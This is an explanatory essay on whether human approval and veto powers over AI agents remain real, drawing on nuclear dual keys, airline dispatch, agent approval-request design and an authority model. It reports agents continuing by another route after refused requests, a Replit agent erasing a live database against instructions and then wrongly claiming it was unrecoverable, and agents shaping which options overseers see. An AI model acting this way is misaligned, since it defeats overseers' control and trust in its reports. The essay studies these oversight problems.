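# Human overseers with a veto over AI agents: whether their authority lasts

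## What an on-site veto is and how it can be lost

A veto is the power to stop a proposed action but not to choose a different one. Presidents hold vetoes over bills, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold them over its resolutions. People now also hold vetoes over AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line, a browser or a company's databases. The agent pauses before some steps, and a person allows or refuses the next action. The veto is on-site when its holder works where the overseen work happens and follows it as it proceeds. Anyone setting up such a veto has to ask whether it will remain a real power or turn, over months, into advice or a formality.

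In a hypothetical software company, an engineering team uses AI agents to write code, change databases and run commands. Before any action that could do damage, an agent pauses and sends an approval request, which asks a person to allow or refuse that specific action. The company has seated an overseer among the engineers to answer these requests. On a normal day 200 arrive, 2 of which would cause harm if approved. For example, one might delete customer records that nobody has backed up, and the other might copy private data to a public website. To check a request properly, the overseer has to read the command, work out what it affects and ask the engineer what it is for. This takes 6 minutes, so checking all 200 would take 20 hours.

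The figure of 200 requests is realistic. Before August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users by default for approval before it ran commands or changed files (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this meant dozens or hundreds of security decisions per developer per day. Those developers were approving their own agents' work while doing other tasks, whereas the overseer in the example has no other job. The 2 harmful requests and the 6 minutes are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

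### Veto, dual key, stop authority, advice

With a veto, the overseer can refuse the request to delete the customer records, and the deletion does not happen. The engineer and the agent then decide what to do instead. They may archive the records, drop the matter, or come back an hour later with a slightly different deletion. The overseer can refuse that one too but cannot order them to archive. Some products offer only this power. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which classifies the ways agents ask permission, treats a bare choice between allow and deny as the minimal interface. A designer also has to decide what happens when the overseer doesn't respond. Some vetoes lapse if the holder doesn't use them in time, while an approval request holds the agent until somebody answers.

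With a dual key, silence blocks the action, because two separate parties must actively consent. The deletion goes through only if an engineer and the overseer both say yes, so if the overseer is at lunch, the agents wait. European law has a similar rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Under the EU's AI Act, in the text given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows exceptions for policing and border control. However, the Act's recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets both people come from the same organisation and lets one of them be the person operating the system. Two colleagues with the same manager and the same deadline are hardly separate parties. The same doubt applies to the deletion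 example if the overseer reports to the head of engineering.

Stop authority is the power to halt work already under way. The agents work without asking first, and the overseer watches and stops them when something looks wrong. The AI Act also calls for this, through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts a high-risk system in a safe state. Stop authority suits damage that builds up slowly. If an agent is corrupting a table row by row, the overseer can save most of the table. It does very little about private data on a public website, because copying the data may take a second and nobody can undo it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns more generally that kill-switches and rollbacks may fail against agents whose actions are consequential and irreversible.

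An overseer in an advisory role can object but cannot prevent anything. They can tell the team that the deletion is a bad idea, but the engineer can go ahead anyway, whether or not they read the message. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on military uses of AI research, argues that affected communities' objections should be able to block a project, whereas consultation only informs it. The power to block is what distinguishes a veto from advice. Advice can still be useful, and an adviser the engineers trust may prevent more bad deletions than a veto holder who is told nothing.

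### What the desk among the engineers adds

An approval request shows one command, but an overseer who sat through the morning meeting also knows things the request leaves out, such as that the team is moving customer records this week and that the test database and the live one have nearly the same name. The request may not make even the command's own effect clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 31 of them part of the trouble was an approval prompt that showed a command and left the user to guess what it would do to the files.

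An overseer who is on site also sees things early. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, and that watching in real time helps them spot mistakes sooner. They also say that material often arrives faster than the person watching can follow, and that having an overseer present does not make the oversight reliable. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, remark that outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept it. An overseer who first hears of a database redesign when an agent asks permission for its last step is in much the same position. The overseer can still refuse, but doing so would throw away a month of other people's work.

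However, an overseer who sits with the engineers also eats lunch with them, depends on them for explanations, and hears about the missed deadline after every refusal. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit when its output is approved, and that separation is harder to keep when the overseer is part of the team. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems or staff, would face the same problem.

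Giving the on-site overseer a veto could also reduce the informal information that made it worth being on site. Part of the 6-minute check is a question to the engineer, who can answer it fully or briefly. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's may share less if the superior can overrule him, because a well-informed superior might do so. When their aims are close, subordination can encourage communication. The superior in their model can also choose a different project, which a veto doesn't allow, so the result applies only loosely to the on-site overseer.

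### Authority on paper and authority in fact

Formal authority is the right to decide, as written in a rule, contract or law. Real authority is actual influence over the decision. A British monarch has the formal authority to refuse assent to any bill Parliament passes, but the last to do so was Queen Anne in 1708, on her ministers' advice.

Aghion and Tirole explain the gap mainly by information. A boss who knows much less than her subordinate will usually approve his proposal for fear of picking something worse, and a boss with too many matters to handle ends up approving many proposals she would not have chosen. This is usually called rubber-stamping, which here means approving without a check that could have led to a refusal.

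In the example, the company handbook states that nothing risky runs without the overseer's consent. This is true whether the overseer reads the requests or approves all 200 without reading them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), such a requirement doesn't offer much protection unless reviewers have adequate information, competence and time, and a practical ability to refuse.

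The two days are hard to tell apart by approval rate. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and suspects that many click by reflex, but it says most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Even a flawless overseer in the example would approve 198 of the 200 requests, or 99%. A better measure is how many of the 2 harmful requests the overseer refuses, but calculating that from a log of clicks requires already knowing which requests were harmful. Anthropic also found that people reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This at least shows that they can refuse, although people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

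### Four routes by which an overseer loses a veto

Sometimes an agent gets around the veto by doing what the overseer refused, or would have refused, in another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, includes a user who refused several permission requests and then saw the agent continue with a different approach. The user could not tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. One interview shows that this happens, but not how often. The overseer may also never get the chance to refuse, because a system's technical access can exceed what anyone has authorised, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. The system could then submit almost all its actions for approval and still do harm through one it did not submit.

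The overseer may also stop checking and answer requests without reading them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested several permission designs, including one in which participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do, what it could never do and when it had to ask. Under that design, 148 overreaching actions ran, and users had personally approved 133 of them. These approvals broke no rule, because the participants had reserved the decisions for themselves, but they decided badly. Other users turn the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let the agent act without prompts, when the alternative was to answer hundreds of them per session. The interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggest that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving,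 so this behavior should not be taken as a sign of growing confidence in the agents.

Capture is the drift of an overseer towards the interests or outlook of the people they oversee. For example, a chaperone on a school trip lets pupils break the curfew because he wants them to like him. A captured overseer may be alert and spend the full 6 minutes on each request, so rest and a lighter load would not help, and a record of time spent would look excellent. With AI agents, some of the influence on the overseer could come from the system itself.

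Lastly, the principal can withdraw the veto. The principal is the body that appoints the overseer and can expand, back or remove the overseer's power; in the example, it is the company's management. A firm that has a senior colleague countersign a new employee's letters will normally end the rule after some months. Management can also, in effect, withdraw the veto without announcing it. If it overturns three refusals in a row, the overseer will probably not bother with a fourth, even if the handbook stays the same.

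Asking what an effective overseer needs leads to nearly the same list. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions: the causal power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An action that bypasses the veto removes causal power, as a broken stop button does. Exhaustion weakens both self-control and knowledge of the situation. Capture leaves the overseer with intentions that no longer fit the role. Withdrawal of the veto from above also removes causal power. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions together are enough to make a person morally responsible. If an overseer lacks them, a company that points to "human approval" after an accident may be blaming someone who could not have prevented it.

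### Erosion and deliberate withdrawal

A veto erodes when it loses its force without anyone deciding that it should. The overseer still has formal authority in the handbook, so people keep relying on it. Managers promise customers that a human approves every risky step, and engineers let doubtful commands through because they expect the overseer to catch them. Openly withdrawing the veto, which may be the right decision, removes the formal and the real authority together, so everyone knows not to rely on it.

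In August 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced approval requests in Claude Code with an automated check that blocks risky actions and lets the rest proceed, as the default for most individual and team plans. It based the decision mainly on a seeded test, in which a known fault is placed among real cases to see whether the overseer catches it. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, one approval request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The figures deserve some suspicion because Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study, and because the testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. But a veto that stops fewer than one in seven dangerous commands was not giving much protection before the change. Anthropic still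 advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A principal can also withdraw a veto deliberately but for bad reasons. For example, a club committee might take away its treasurer's right to refuse expenses a week after he refused the chairman's. Good and bad withdrawals differ in the evidence behind the decision and in what replaces the veto.

Some changes fit neither description well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work) to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead intervene when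 something goes wrong. On that reading, they replace a veto with stop authority, in the terms used above. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but about nine turns in ten still ran without interruption. Also, not every interruption is an act of oversight, since 17% of them happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

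Whether an overseer loses by trading advance approval for the ability to intervene later depends on the action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API appear irreversible. For most of the others, an overseer who can stop the agent and repair the damage gives up little by not approving in advance. But deleting customer records without a backup can't be undone, so the overseer has to refuse before it starts.

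## Whether an action can go ahead without the overseer

Suppose the overseer in the software company refuses to let an agent delete the customer records. Something then has to enforce the refusal. It could be a lock that gives the agent credentials for the live database only if the overseer consents. It could be a law that forbids the company to delete such records without a second signature. The deletion is then still possible, but somebody may be fined or lose a licence. Or it could be a company procedure that requires staff and software to wait for consent, though management can rewrite the procedure whenever it likes.

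A real example of each shows how much they differ:

| | What somebody submits | Who must consent | If nobody answers | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lock:** Thor nuclear missiles in Britain, 1958–1963 | The launch of a missile | The British and American governments, each through an officer with a key | No launch | Both governments together; after five years, either could end the agreement with six months' notice |
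| **Law:** release of a US airline flight | The plan for one flight | The captain and a dispatcher on the ground | The flight may not leave | The federal regulator or Congress, but not the airline |
| **Company procedure:** an AI agent's approval request | One command or use of a tool | Whoever the company or the user has chosen | Usually no action, though some systems ask somebody else | The company, its developers and often the user |

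### Two keys for one missile

In February 1958 the United States agreed to supply Britain with Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England. The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) made their launch "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". British crews would operate the missiles, and the United States would keep custody of the nuclear warheads. Hansard (1958) records that Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, told Parliament a launch needed a "joint positive decision" by the governments, not by military commanders. He declined to explain how the two governments would consult.

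*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the dual key worked. A launch order had to come down two separate chains of command, one from Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, and one from the Air Ministry in London. At the missile site, a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Time magazine described two widely printed newspaper pictures that were supposed to be reassuring. One showed the American keys hanging from a major's neck, and the other showed the switch they fitted, which had the settings War and Peace.

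The lock had faults, and in 1960 a missile became armed by accident. Engineers then fixed the problem on every missile in the force. Twigge and Scott think it almost inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto. They are less certain about the American one, especially in the early years, although they found no suggestion that any British crew considered overriding it. So although the agreement gave the two governments equal vetoes, the American veto may have been easier to override at the launch site.

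A bigger change came from an ordinary policy decision to fit the warheads to the missiles in advance. Under the original plan, the warheads would sit in storage until a crisis. Getting the missiles ready would then take 57 hours if the warheads were at a central store, or 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases. With the warheads already fitted, it would take 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and the Air Ministry wanted the warheads on the missiles. Christian Herter, the US Secretary of State, was told that under this arrangement "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". The decision came in May 1960 all the same. The Americans kept their veto, but they lost the added safeguard of storing the warheads apart from the missiles.

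The lock also covered only the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, the head of Britain's bomber and missile force, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. He broke no rule, he knew that American officers at the sites would report it, and most of the force stood at fairly high readiness on a normal day. But if one party can prepare everything up to the last step alone, the other can object only at that step. An overseer of AI agents has the same problem if the agents need approval only for the final deletion of the database.

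The key gave Britain a real veto over 60 missiles, but Britain could at best advise on whether the United States should attack Cuba and risk a war in which those missiles might be used. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, feared that the Soviet Union would respond to an attack by moving against Berlin. President Kennedy had promised to speak to Macmillan before doing anything drastic, but Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, warned ministers that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted".

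The dual key lasted within that narrow scope. Britain decided in 1962 to retire Thor because it was expensive and too vulnerable to survive a first strike. Both governments still had their vetoes when the last missiles left their sites in August 1963. The agreement helped, because neither government could revise or end it alone during its first five years.

### Whoever sets the code

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. Thor missiles never had one. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and his officials worried that somebody might fire the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey without permission. Kennedy had already ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe that June. A crew can guard a locked weapon for years without being able to use it, because the code comes only with the order to fire.

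Much of the American military resisted these locks at first, partly because a malfunction could disable the weapons in a war. According to Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, Strategic Air Command was so worried about missing codes that it set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left it there until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. This doesn't quite contradict Blair, because a code can be set without being used. If Blair is right, the lock worked as designed but restrained nobody, because the organisation it was meant to restrain had chosen the code.

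"No answer, no action" is also harder to keep to when inaction could be disastrous. If an enemy's first strike killed the president, a strict lock would prevent retaliation, and an enemy who knew this might be more tempted to strike. From Eisenhower onwards, presidents therefore gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Cross had a similar authority in Britain. Deleting customer records is an easier case, because the company loses very little by waiting until Monday. An agent defending a network against an ongoing attack is closer to the nuclear case, and its owner will be tempted to authorise some actions in advance.

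### Two signatures required by law

In the United States, the captain and a dispatcher must both agree before a scheduled airline flight leaves. The dispatcher is a federally licensed employee on the ground who works out the route and fuel and studies the weather. Federal rules make the two jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight, and they may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. If the dispatcher refuses, the captain can't lawfully take off.

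A captain could still start the engines without approval, but the prospect of losing a licence is a deterrent, and the airline faces penalties of its own. Such penalties work well when the people involved expect to be around afterwards and to care about the consequences. They would do little to restrain an AI agent directly, since an agent has no licence to lose, but they could restrain the company that runs it.

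The dispatcher has a full veto at the gate, because the flight can't leave without their countersignature. That authority weakens once the aircraft is in the air and the captain is in command. The dispatcher still follows the flight, passes on information about hazards and has a duty to cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it can't continue safely. But in an emergency the captain may depart from the rules, and the dispatcher can't reach the controls.

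The arrangement dates from the federal reforms of the late 1930s, which followed a series of airline crashes, including one in 1935 that killed Senator Bronson Cutting. It still applies to scheduled airlines, so the legal rule has lasted more than 80 years. Its survival alone doesn't show that dispatchers use it well, because careful checking and rubber-stamping produce much the same paperwork.

Still, the dispatcher has some advantages over the overseer in the software company. The airline pays both signers and loses money on every delay, but it can't abolish the second signature to save time. The dispatcher also has a personal reason to refuse a bad plan, because the regulator can hold them responsible for releasing it. However, lawmakers can remove the requirement. The Soviet state, for example, required political commissars to countersign army commanders' orders, and withdrew that power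 more than once.

The EU AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification, in Article 14(5), is also a legal countersignature. If one of the two people doesn't respond, the organisation may not act on the match. The rest of Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems in general, such as those that sort job applications. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too readily, disregard the output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

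None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the legislature postponed them through an amending law that took effect six days earlier. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include biometric identification and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The legislature can therefore delay Article 14, although a company can't.

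### How an approval request works

When an agent in the software company tries to delete 4,000 customer records, a well-built system takes several steps before and after it requests the overseer's approval. Simpler products may skip some.

The software first sorts the action by risk. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent software, uses five tiers. Reading files and changing a private working copy happen automatically. A draft that colleagues can see and anyone can reverse produces a notice. Sending an email, publishing grades or releasing new software needs a person to approve that exact action. Deleting data needs approval from two people, or an emergency procedure with stricter identity checks and a later review.

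Designers differ on which actions can go ahead without the overseer. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, calls for one reviewer even for low-risk changes. It also advises against letting a language model sort actions by risk if the model has read the same untrusted material that informed the request, because hostile text in that material could lead the model to rate a dangerous action as safe. Fixed rules should determine the final rating. The sorting matters because the overseer never sees an action that the software has put in an automatic tier.

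Next, the software stops just before the deletion and saves the pending call. In the system that Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes, the software records which tool the agent was about to use and with what inputs. Nothing more happens until somebody approves or rejects the call. If the overseer approves, the agent's program restarts from the beginning, reads the results of finished steps from a log instead of repeating them, and then carries out the approved step.

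The approval also has to apply to only one action. Otherwise, if the overseer approved the deletion of 4,000 old records, the agent could use that approval to delete the whole table. UT Austin solves this with a digest, a short string of characters that the software calculates from the full text of the request. Changing even one character of the request gives a different digest. The approval contains the digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a number that works only once. Immediately before the deletion, the software recalculates the digest and refuses to go ahead if it has changed, the approval has expired or somebody has already used the number.

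An approval can become outdated even if the request stays the same. For example, the overseer may approve a deletion because a backup exists, and a colleague may remove the backup ten minutes later. So the software checks the facts behind the approval again just before the deletion. If any of them has changed, it stops and prepares a new request. After the deletion, it records who approved what in a receipt and checks the result in the database itself, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

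Those 15 minutes limit how long a "yes" remains valid. A separate setting controls how long the agent waits for an answer. One example in Cloudflare's documentation allows seven days, and another sends a reminder after 4 hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. AWS recommends that a request normally be refused if nobody answers in time, and UT Austin tells students never to treat an operator's absence as consent. If the request goes to a manager, a human still makes the decision, but that manager may never have seen the database and may want the project finished.

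These safeguards protect the company only where somebody has built them. UT Austin points out that an agent running unattended, for example on a schedule overnight, has no one to ask, so the permission prompts of interactive coding tools don't appear. The lecture gives the example of an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, that erased a live database in July 2025, including records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly told it to change nothing, but nothing enforced that instruction, and the agent held credentials that worked on the live system. The agent then wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the records.

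An approval step may be easy to remove. In Cloudflare's example, a developer uses a single setting in the program to require approval for a tool. Another developer who finds the pauses annoying can delete that setting, and the overseer might not notice, because requests would also stop arriving if the agent no longer needed the tool.

Users can also remove the approval step, often through a button on the request itself. A standing approval lets later actions of the same kind go ahead without asking. AWS accepts this for routine operations if each approval covers one specific command or resource and somebody can revoke it. It rejects blanket approvals for a whole type of operation, since nobody would then review any of them. Many tools nevertheless let users approve everything automatically, as the users in 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files had done. Carelessness is only part of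 the reason, since AWS itself says that sending every action to a human leads to rubber-stamping.

A company can turn part of this procedure into a lock by controlling the credentials. In one of AWS's designs, a separate approval application holds the credentials that restart a paused task, so the reviewer's decision goes through that application. In an international report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list human oversight and least privilege among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. An approval step depends heavily on it, because an agent with other ways to take the same action can go ahead without asking.

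Even then, the lock restrains the agent far more than the company, because management can order whoever administers the credentials to hand them out. The Thor agreement was different because neither government could change it alone for five years. A company that wanted the same protection in case its managers later became impatient would have to give one key to someone it doesn't employ and can't overrule.

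### Whether a lock helps the overseer decide well

A common objection to all these mechanisms is that they protect the veto but not the judgement behind it. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which requires two authorised people at a critical step so that nobody can act alone, is good evidence for this. According to the National Park Service, which preserves a former Minuteman missile site, two launch officers check that a coded order is authentic, take a key each and turn the keys together. Either officer can stop that pair from launching by refusing.

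But the officers check only whether the order is genuine, and a genuine order can still be terrible. Harold Hering, an Air Force major, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. The president needs no second person's consent to give the order, so two officers can follow every step correctly and still carry out one person's mistake.

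A digest has the same limit. It guarantees that the command the overseer approved is the command that runs. If the overseer approves a command without reading it, and the command lists the wrong 4,000 records for deletion, the software will still delete them.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a more general version of the objection. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight expected of them. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, so they sometimes follow advice that is wrong and override advice that is right. Green also thinks such policies can do harm, because a human signature makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor shift the blame to whoever signed.

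One reply is that the law can require institutions to supply what an individual lacks. Federal rules limit dispatchers' hours, which a tired dispatcher can't do alone, and require training and a licence. Similarly, Article 14 makes the system's maker responsible for the design of the approval screen, which an overseer can't change even if it is confusing. On this view, Green's evidence is a reason not to leave one untrained person alone with an algorithm, but it is weaker evidence about a well-supported person.

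I think this reply is partly right, and Green's own proposal goes in the same direction. He wants an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned human oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review that case. The remaining disagreement is over proof. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it sets no share of errors that they must catch. Anthropic's paid testers had a working veto over the dangerous command and still caught it only 13.6% of the time. Training and a lighter workload might improve that figure, but someone would have to measure it again.

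However, the design of a lock can affect the overseer's judgement. To bind an approval to an exact action, the software has to spell out the action, and it can show the overseer the same details, such as which records it affects, how many, when, and whether a backup exists. This gives the overseer much more to judge than a request to "clean up the database". AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the possible consequences, because reviewing only the proposed action is a formality.

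A lock can also affect how much time the overseer has to decide. Under the plan to keep Thor's warheads in storage, a launch would have taken at least a day to prepare, which either government could have used to find out more or to talk the other out of it. Fitting the warheads removed that delay. A British-American *Aide Memoire* from 1958 had already advised the two governments to arrange to reach their joint decision within the expected radar warning time, since they couldn't count on intelligence to give them longer. It added that the warning time would become even shorter once ballistic missiles were the main threat.

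## What the overseer knows compared with the agent

Even with a lock that nobody can bypass, an overseer who knows much less than the agent will tend to rubber-stamp its requests. Aghion and Tirole's mathematical model of rubber-stamping is simple enough to work through with numbers, and it shows how far control can shift to the agent.

### A model of who really decides

In the model, a superior and a subordinate choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical at first. The superior and subordinate may have different favourites, and each would find at least one project very bad, so neither wants to choose at random. In the software company, the overseer is the superior, an AI agent is the subordinate, and the projects are different ways of dealing with old customer records.

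The overseer has probability E of learning what every option is worth, and the agent has probability e. Each otherwise learns nothing. An informed overseer chooses their favourite option whatever the agent recommends, while an uninformed overseer approves an informed agent's recommendation. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The agent therefore effectively decides when it is informed and the overseer isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

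How much the overseer loses in those cases depends on how closely its interests match the agent's. If the overseer gains B from its best option, it can expect to gain αB from the agent's favourite, where α is a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the overseer and the agent have the same favourite.

Finding out about the options takes effort, and the cost of that effort, g(E), rises more and more steeply as E increases. The overseer's expected result is:

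EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The first part comes from the cases the overseer decides and the second from the cases the agent decides. Now suppose the overseer studies the options slightly harder. They get B slightly more often, but in those extra cases they could have expected αeB anyway by trusting the agent. The extra study therefore gains them only (1 − αe)B. It stops being worthwhile when this equals the cost of a little more effort, written g′(E):

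(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

As the agent becomes better informed, the left-hand side shrinks and the overseer gains less by studying the options. If B = 1, α = 0.8 and g(E) = E²/2, then g′(E) = E, and the condition becomes E = 1 − 0.8e. The table gives the results for four levels of e.

| Agent is informed (e) | Overseer is informed and decides (E) | Agent really decides | Neither is informed, so nothing happens |
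|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| 80% | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| 95% | 24% | 72% | 4% |

As the agent improves from the first row to the last, its share of the decisions rises from 20% to about 72%, although the company's written rules stay the same. The overseer's expected result, net of effort, rises from 0.58 to 0.79. If the overseer had kept E at 60% with the better agent, it would have been only 0.72. So in this model, it is sensible for the overseer to give up some control as the agent becomes more capable.

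That conclusion depends on the overseer being right about α. If α is really 0.4, an overseer facing the best agent in the table should be informed in 62% of cases instead of 24%. With a new AI system, the overseer may have little basis for estimating α, and several months of harmless requests won't reveal much about an action the agent takes once a year.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate's effort also depends on the superior's. A subordinate's research only affects the choice when the superior is uninformed, so a superior who studies everything gives the subordinate less reason to do any research. The superior can therefore benefit from doing less research. It's less clear that this argument applies to an AI agent, whose ability comes mostly from training and doesn't fall when an overseer refuses a request. In the table, e rises only because the company has installed a better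 agent.

### If the overseer can only block

Unlike the superior in the model, a veto holder can't choose a better project, which greatly affects how much they should study. In the simplest version of the model, the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing. A veto holder in the superior's position would never want to refuse it, so they would have no reason to find out anything.

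Checking is useful to a veto holder only if some requests are harmful. The gain from one check is the probability that the request is harmful multiplied by the damage a refusal would prevent. If 2 of 200 requests are harmful, that probability is 1%. If a better agent made only 2 harmful requests in 2,000, each check would still take 6 minutes but would be worth a tenth as much.

An uninformed veto holder can still have some power. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the serious options would harm the superior. The subordinate can provide "hard" information, which the superior can verify immediately and without effort, so the superior can withhold approval until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful option. An overseer who knows nothing about the customer records could similarly refuse every deletion without a confirmation from the backup system. The agent's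 assurance that a backup exists would be "soft" information, which the overseer can't verify, so demanding it would achieve much less.

In the model, the overseer learns everything or nothing and always knows which, but a real overseer may believe a false explanation and so feel informed when they aren't. The choice in the model also happens only once, so nobody gets better or worse at making it.

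### Who chooses the options

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate chooses which findings to report. This choice gives the subordinate even more power over someone who can only accept or refuse.

Suppose the agent has four options for the old customer records. To the overseer, archiving them so that staff can still search them is worth 10, compressing them into a file that takes a day to open is worth 2, leaving them alone is worth 0, and deleting them is worth −50. Compression is quickest, so the agent proposes it. The overseer compares 2 with 0 and approves, even though archiving would have been five times as good. The veto rules out deletion, but the agent chooses among the other three options.

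Political scientists call this agenda control. It becomes stronger when doing nothing is harmful. If the disk is nearly full and the website will crash within the hour, leaving the records alone might be worth −20, and a rational overseer would approve anything better than that. Whoever chooses when to ask the overseer therefore has power too. In an extension of their model, Aghion and Tirole find that superiors investigate less when a decision is more urgent. They add that a subordinate with a project the superior would dislike might gain by proposing it late, although a superior who realised this could respond to lateness by investigating more closely.

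An AI agent can do this without scheming. It may propose compression because that was the first method that worked, or because the approval screen has room for only one action. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the software could show several alternatives before a consequential step. That would help if archiving were one of them, but the agent may well be the one that writes the list. The overseer can also keep refusing until somebody offers to archive the records, and an engineering team with a deadline may give in, but the overseer has to know that archiving is possible.

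### A separate source of information

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania accidentally created a good test of whether people notice when a machine is wrong. Workers at its child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

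De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the software should have displayed and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers clearly paid attention to the software, since the investigation rate for calls that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% before it arrived to 71% afterwards. But they didn't follow it blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest.

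A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family, so the workers weren't necessarily right when they agreed with it. The investigations offer some further evidence that they were. When workers sent an investigator to a family whose displayed score in that range was too low, the agency opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for the other investigated calls in that range.

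The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They chose to investigate 66% of all calls that the software labelled mandatory, and a lower share, 57%, of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They needed a supervisor's approval to refuse an investigation, which may have discouraged some refusals.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it was important that workers could still hear the call and open the county's records themselves. Those records contained the correct history even when the software had read it as zero. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. Because the study used past events rather than an experiment, it can't separate the effect of this experience from that of access to the calls and records. It also leaves open whether staff hired after the software arrived would do as well.

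I think this is encouraging for a veto over AI agents, but only if the overseer has something like those records. Read-only access to the customer database would do, as would a conversation with the engineer. If the overseer sees only the agent's request, an agent that mistakes the live database for the test one will pass that mistake on. The county's fault was also mild in most cases, and it affected scores regardless of what the workers would notice. Overseers could do much worse at catching errors that an agent has hidden or that its training has made hard to spot.

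### When the AI would do better alone

The hotline workers knew things that the software had missed, but often the person has no such advantage. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

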